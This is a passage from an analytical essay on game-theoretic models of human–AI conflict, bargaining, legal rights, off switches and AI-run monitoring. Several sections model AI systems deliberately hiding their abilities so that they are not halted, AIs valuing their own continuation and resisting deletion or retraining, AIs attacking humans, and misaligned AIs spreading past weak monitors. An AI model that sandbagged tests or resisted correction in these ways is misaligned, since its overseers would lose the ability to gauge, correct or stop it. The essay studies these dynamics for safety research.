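People could try to agree on terms with the AI before it becomes independent, but it may have no reason to keep its promises once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post about rival states, summarises James Fearon's 1995 argument that rational states fight mainly because they hide or misjudge their strength, or because they can't make a settlement binding. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI, because AI capabilities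 are hard to measure and could rise suddenly.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example of a war between humans and an AI that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer to split everything equally. Now suppose the AI will soon be strong enough to win 95% of the time. It could then expect 76% from a war and would refuse any agreement that gave it less, so humans could hope for at most 24%. Humans who foresee this do better to fight now, while they can expect 40%. A lasting equal split would be better for both sides, but the AI can't credibly promise to honour it once it is stronger.

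In Mohseni's version, humans can halt the transition to more capable AI and keep today's agreement, without starting a war. They do so whenever they expect a worse agreement later, which is wasteful if both sides would gain from continuing on terms that the AI could be held to. One calculation raises the AI's capability from 2 to 100 and tries many later levels of independence and bargaining power. Humans halt wastefully in 65% of these cases if the AI has no alignment, in 86% if its alignment is 0.8, in 43% at 0.99 and in none at 0.998. The share first rises because an AI with an alignment of 0.8 treats people very well while it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting it grow.

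Mohseni proves that humans would never halt wastefully if the AI could bind itself in advance. That commitment has to hold against an AI that may later be clever enough to get around it, and its terms depend on which side is stronger when they agree to it. People should therefore set it up while they can still halt. For example, a council that signs a ten-year contract with an AI company before dismissing its hydrologists will get better terms than one that signs afterwards. A court can enforce that contract against the company, but no court could enforce a commitment against an AI that had become stronger than the state.

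### Why a rule of halting capable AIs can backfire

To halt an AI in time, people have to know how capable it has become. Mohseni proves that if they decide to halt any AI that tests show to be highly capable, then under certain conditions every highly capable AI will hide its ability, whether or not it is aligned.

In this example, 30 of 100 AIs are highly capable, and 40% of the AIs at each ability level are misaligned. Letting a highly capable AI continue is worth 10 points to people if it is aligned and −20 if it is misaligned. The average is −2, so people halt every AI they know to be highly capable. Letting a less capable AI continue is worth 2 points to them. An AI gains 10 points by continuing and loses 2 by hiding its ability, and the tests expose 30% of the AIs that hide.

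A highly capable AI that shows its ability gets nothing, because people halt it. If it hides its ability, it has a 70% chance of continuing, so it expects 7 − 2 = 5 points. An aligned AI gains at least as much from hiding, because it also values the good it could do. So all 30 hide, and 21 succeed. People see 91 AIs that look weak and let them all continue, for a total of 98 points. If the tests had shown every AI's true ability, people would have got 140.

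Of the nine AIs that the tests expose, 40% are misaligned on average, the same share as before. Humans therefore learn nothing about an AI's goals by catching it hiding its ability. Here the aligned AIs also hide their ability, the reverse of the case in which misaligned advisors imitate honest ones.

Better tests would solve the problem, but in this example they would have to expose more than 80% of the AIs that hide their abilities. Mohseni recommends that decisions to halt not depend on ability alone. An AI that could win permission to continue by proving its good intentions would have less reason to look weak, although such proof is hard to obtain. The theorem also assumes that even an aligned AI values continuing and will deceive people to continue. If developers trained an AI to report its abilities truthfully regardless of the consequences, the theorem would not apply to it.

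### Whether trade and legal rights could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs something to lose. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can delete or retrain it at will. They argue that a misaligned AI that expects this is in a prisoner's dilemma with humans. Each side gets 3,000 points if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

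A legal right not to be deleted might not help either. Humans could exploit the AI without destroying it, keeping 3,500 of the 5,000 points and leaving it 1,500. The AI would accept this, because war would bring it only 1,000. But if attacking an unprepared opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would also have to give something up every day to honor such a right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

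Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Nobody could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, since no court would survive the breach, but courts can enforce millions of small deals. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 points from an attack.

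They leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. That is too optimistic, because if each side values the next deal at 99% of the current one, even an endless series of deals is worth only 300 points. To pass 5,000, each side has to value the next deal at more than 99.94% of the current one. This is easy with frequent trade, since a side that discounts the future by 5% a year needs only about 84 deals a year.

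Even then, peace is not guaranteed, because the prisoner's dilemma has become an *assurance game*, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. How confident each side must be that the other will cooperate depends on the value of trade.

| Value of long-term trade to each side | How likely the other side must be to cooperate before cooperating pays |
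|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

If trade is only slightly better than a successful attack, a little suspicion is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein think that law can help by showing each side what the other intends. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues similarly that legal freedoms would give AIs less reason to deceive people. This fits the result about hiding, since an AI that does not expect people to halt it gains nothing by looking weak.

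### What people would have to sell

Humans can trade with an AI only as long as they have something to offer it. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or make ten repairs to its data centre in an hour, while a person can make one repair an hour. Each repair the person makes frees six minutes of the AI's time, worth 10 units of research, so the AI gains if it pays the person anything less than that.

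But the person also uses land and energy. If these could run the AI for another 12 minutes, they are worth 20 units of research to it, and an AI that doesn't care about people would do better to take them. Suppose the AI then becomes ten times faster at both research and repairs. The person's hour is still worth 10 units, but the land and energy are now worth 200. If the AI becomes faster only at research, the person's hour rises to 100 units. So Salib and Goldstein's claim that human work can become more valuable as AI improves holds when the AI improves less at the tasks people do than at other tasks. They accept that trade could fail if AIs run short of something people need to live, such as energy, but say a powerful AI might end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors.

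Salib and Goldstein also limit their proposal to AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. An AI that needed nothing from humanity, and could defeat it with almost no losses, would have no reason to respect contracts. To stop AIs from reaching that point, they would deny them any right to copy or improve themselves without oversight. They would also ensure that conflict remained damaging to the AIs, perhaps with a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips, or with an off switch that works only some of the time.

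The off switch has an advantage over other kinds of damage in Mohseni's model because a 25% chance of stopping the AI completely would threaten a quarter of its expected output, however capable it became. Humans need to threaten only a fifth, so even a fully independent AI might leave them better off than before. For this to work, the switch must keep its 25% chance as the AI becomes more capable. The AI must also believe that people would use the switch, which is doubtful if their hospitals and power stations would stop too.

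### Which assumptions could fail

Mohseni's proofs show what follows from certain conditions. They do not show that the world is heading towards those conditions.

| Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| An uncaring AI can leave humans better off only if its dependence and the damage they can do to it together exceed the share they need | Proved in the model |
| Greater capability will make AI more independent and the damage humans can do relatively smaller | Assumed |
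| A fully independent AI with a capability of 100 needs an alignment of at least 0.97 in the fivefold example | Proved, in the model's units |
| The alignment required will approach 1 | Proved only if the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's |
| Capable AIs of every kind will hide from a halting rule | Proved for AIs that value continuing, if hiding is cheap and hard enough to detect and highly capable AIs are not too common |

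The assumption that AI will become independent is plausible if robots build and maintain the data centres. It could fail if new tasks for people keep appearing, and in the model, exchange could then continue to benefit both sides.

An AI with limited wants would weaken the fourth conclusion. In Mohseni's cases where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the AI's goals grew with its capability and 0.51 if they did not. Economic growth can have a similar effect. If capability rises from 10 to 100 but resources in human hands also become ten times more productive, humans need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. An uncaring AI would still have no reason to leave them even that 0.02, but an AI would have to care far less than it would without the growth.

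Mohseni cites Barnett for the view that satisfying people would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for people who want only goods and services. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care enough to let them, and the better their corrections work, the more it has to care. This difficulty doesn't arise in the off-switch game because, by assumption, the AI wants whatever the human wants.

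An AI that does not need people might also leave them alone. If it took nothing they had, they could refuse to deal with it and go back to living as they did before. Mohseni agrees, but points out that the AI could make them poorer without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Being left alone therefore protects people only if the AI wants little of what they own.

### Who would enforce the rules

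Laws could still protect people who have lost their leverage, as they already protect many who could not defend themselves, but somebody has to enforce them. Mohseni argues that if the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them, and if it has a built-in constraint to obey the law, that constraint is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, people depend instead on whoever controls it. Laws would therefore protect people only if their enforcers are trustworthy and strong enough.

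In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) agree with the philosopher Totschnig that trying to keep a very capable AI under permanent control could provoke the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. They propose raising AI somewhat as parents raise a child, gradually relaxing control until people negotiate with it instead of constraining it. They replace the usual game-theoretic equilibrium with others, including the Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. But an AI that acts this way already cares about people. If the upbringing fails, people may find out only after giving up the control they would need to respond.

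Well-aligned AIs may not stay in the majority. Developers and customers constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni considers what happens if the versions that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose an aligned version leaves people a fifth of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. The misaligned version spreads unless penalties take, on average, at least a fifth of its resources. If each misaligned AI that is caught loses half its resources, monitors have to catch at least 40% of them to stop the spread.

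If AIs do the monitoring, they catch fewer misaligned versions as more of the monitors are misaligned. Suppose a wholly aligned population would catch 80%, and the rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors that are misaligned. Misaligned versions then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population. The flood-prone city could use its hydrologists, if it still employs them.
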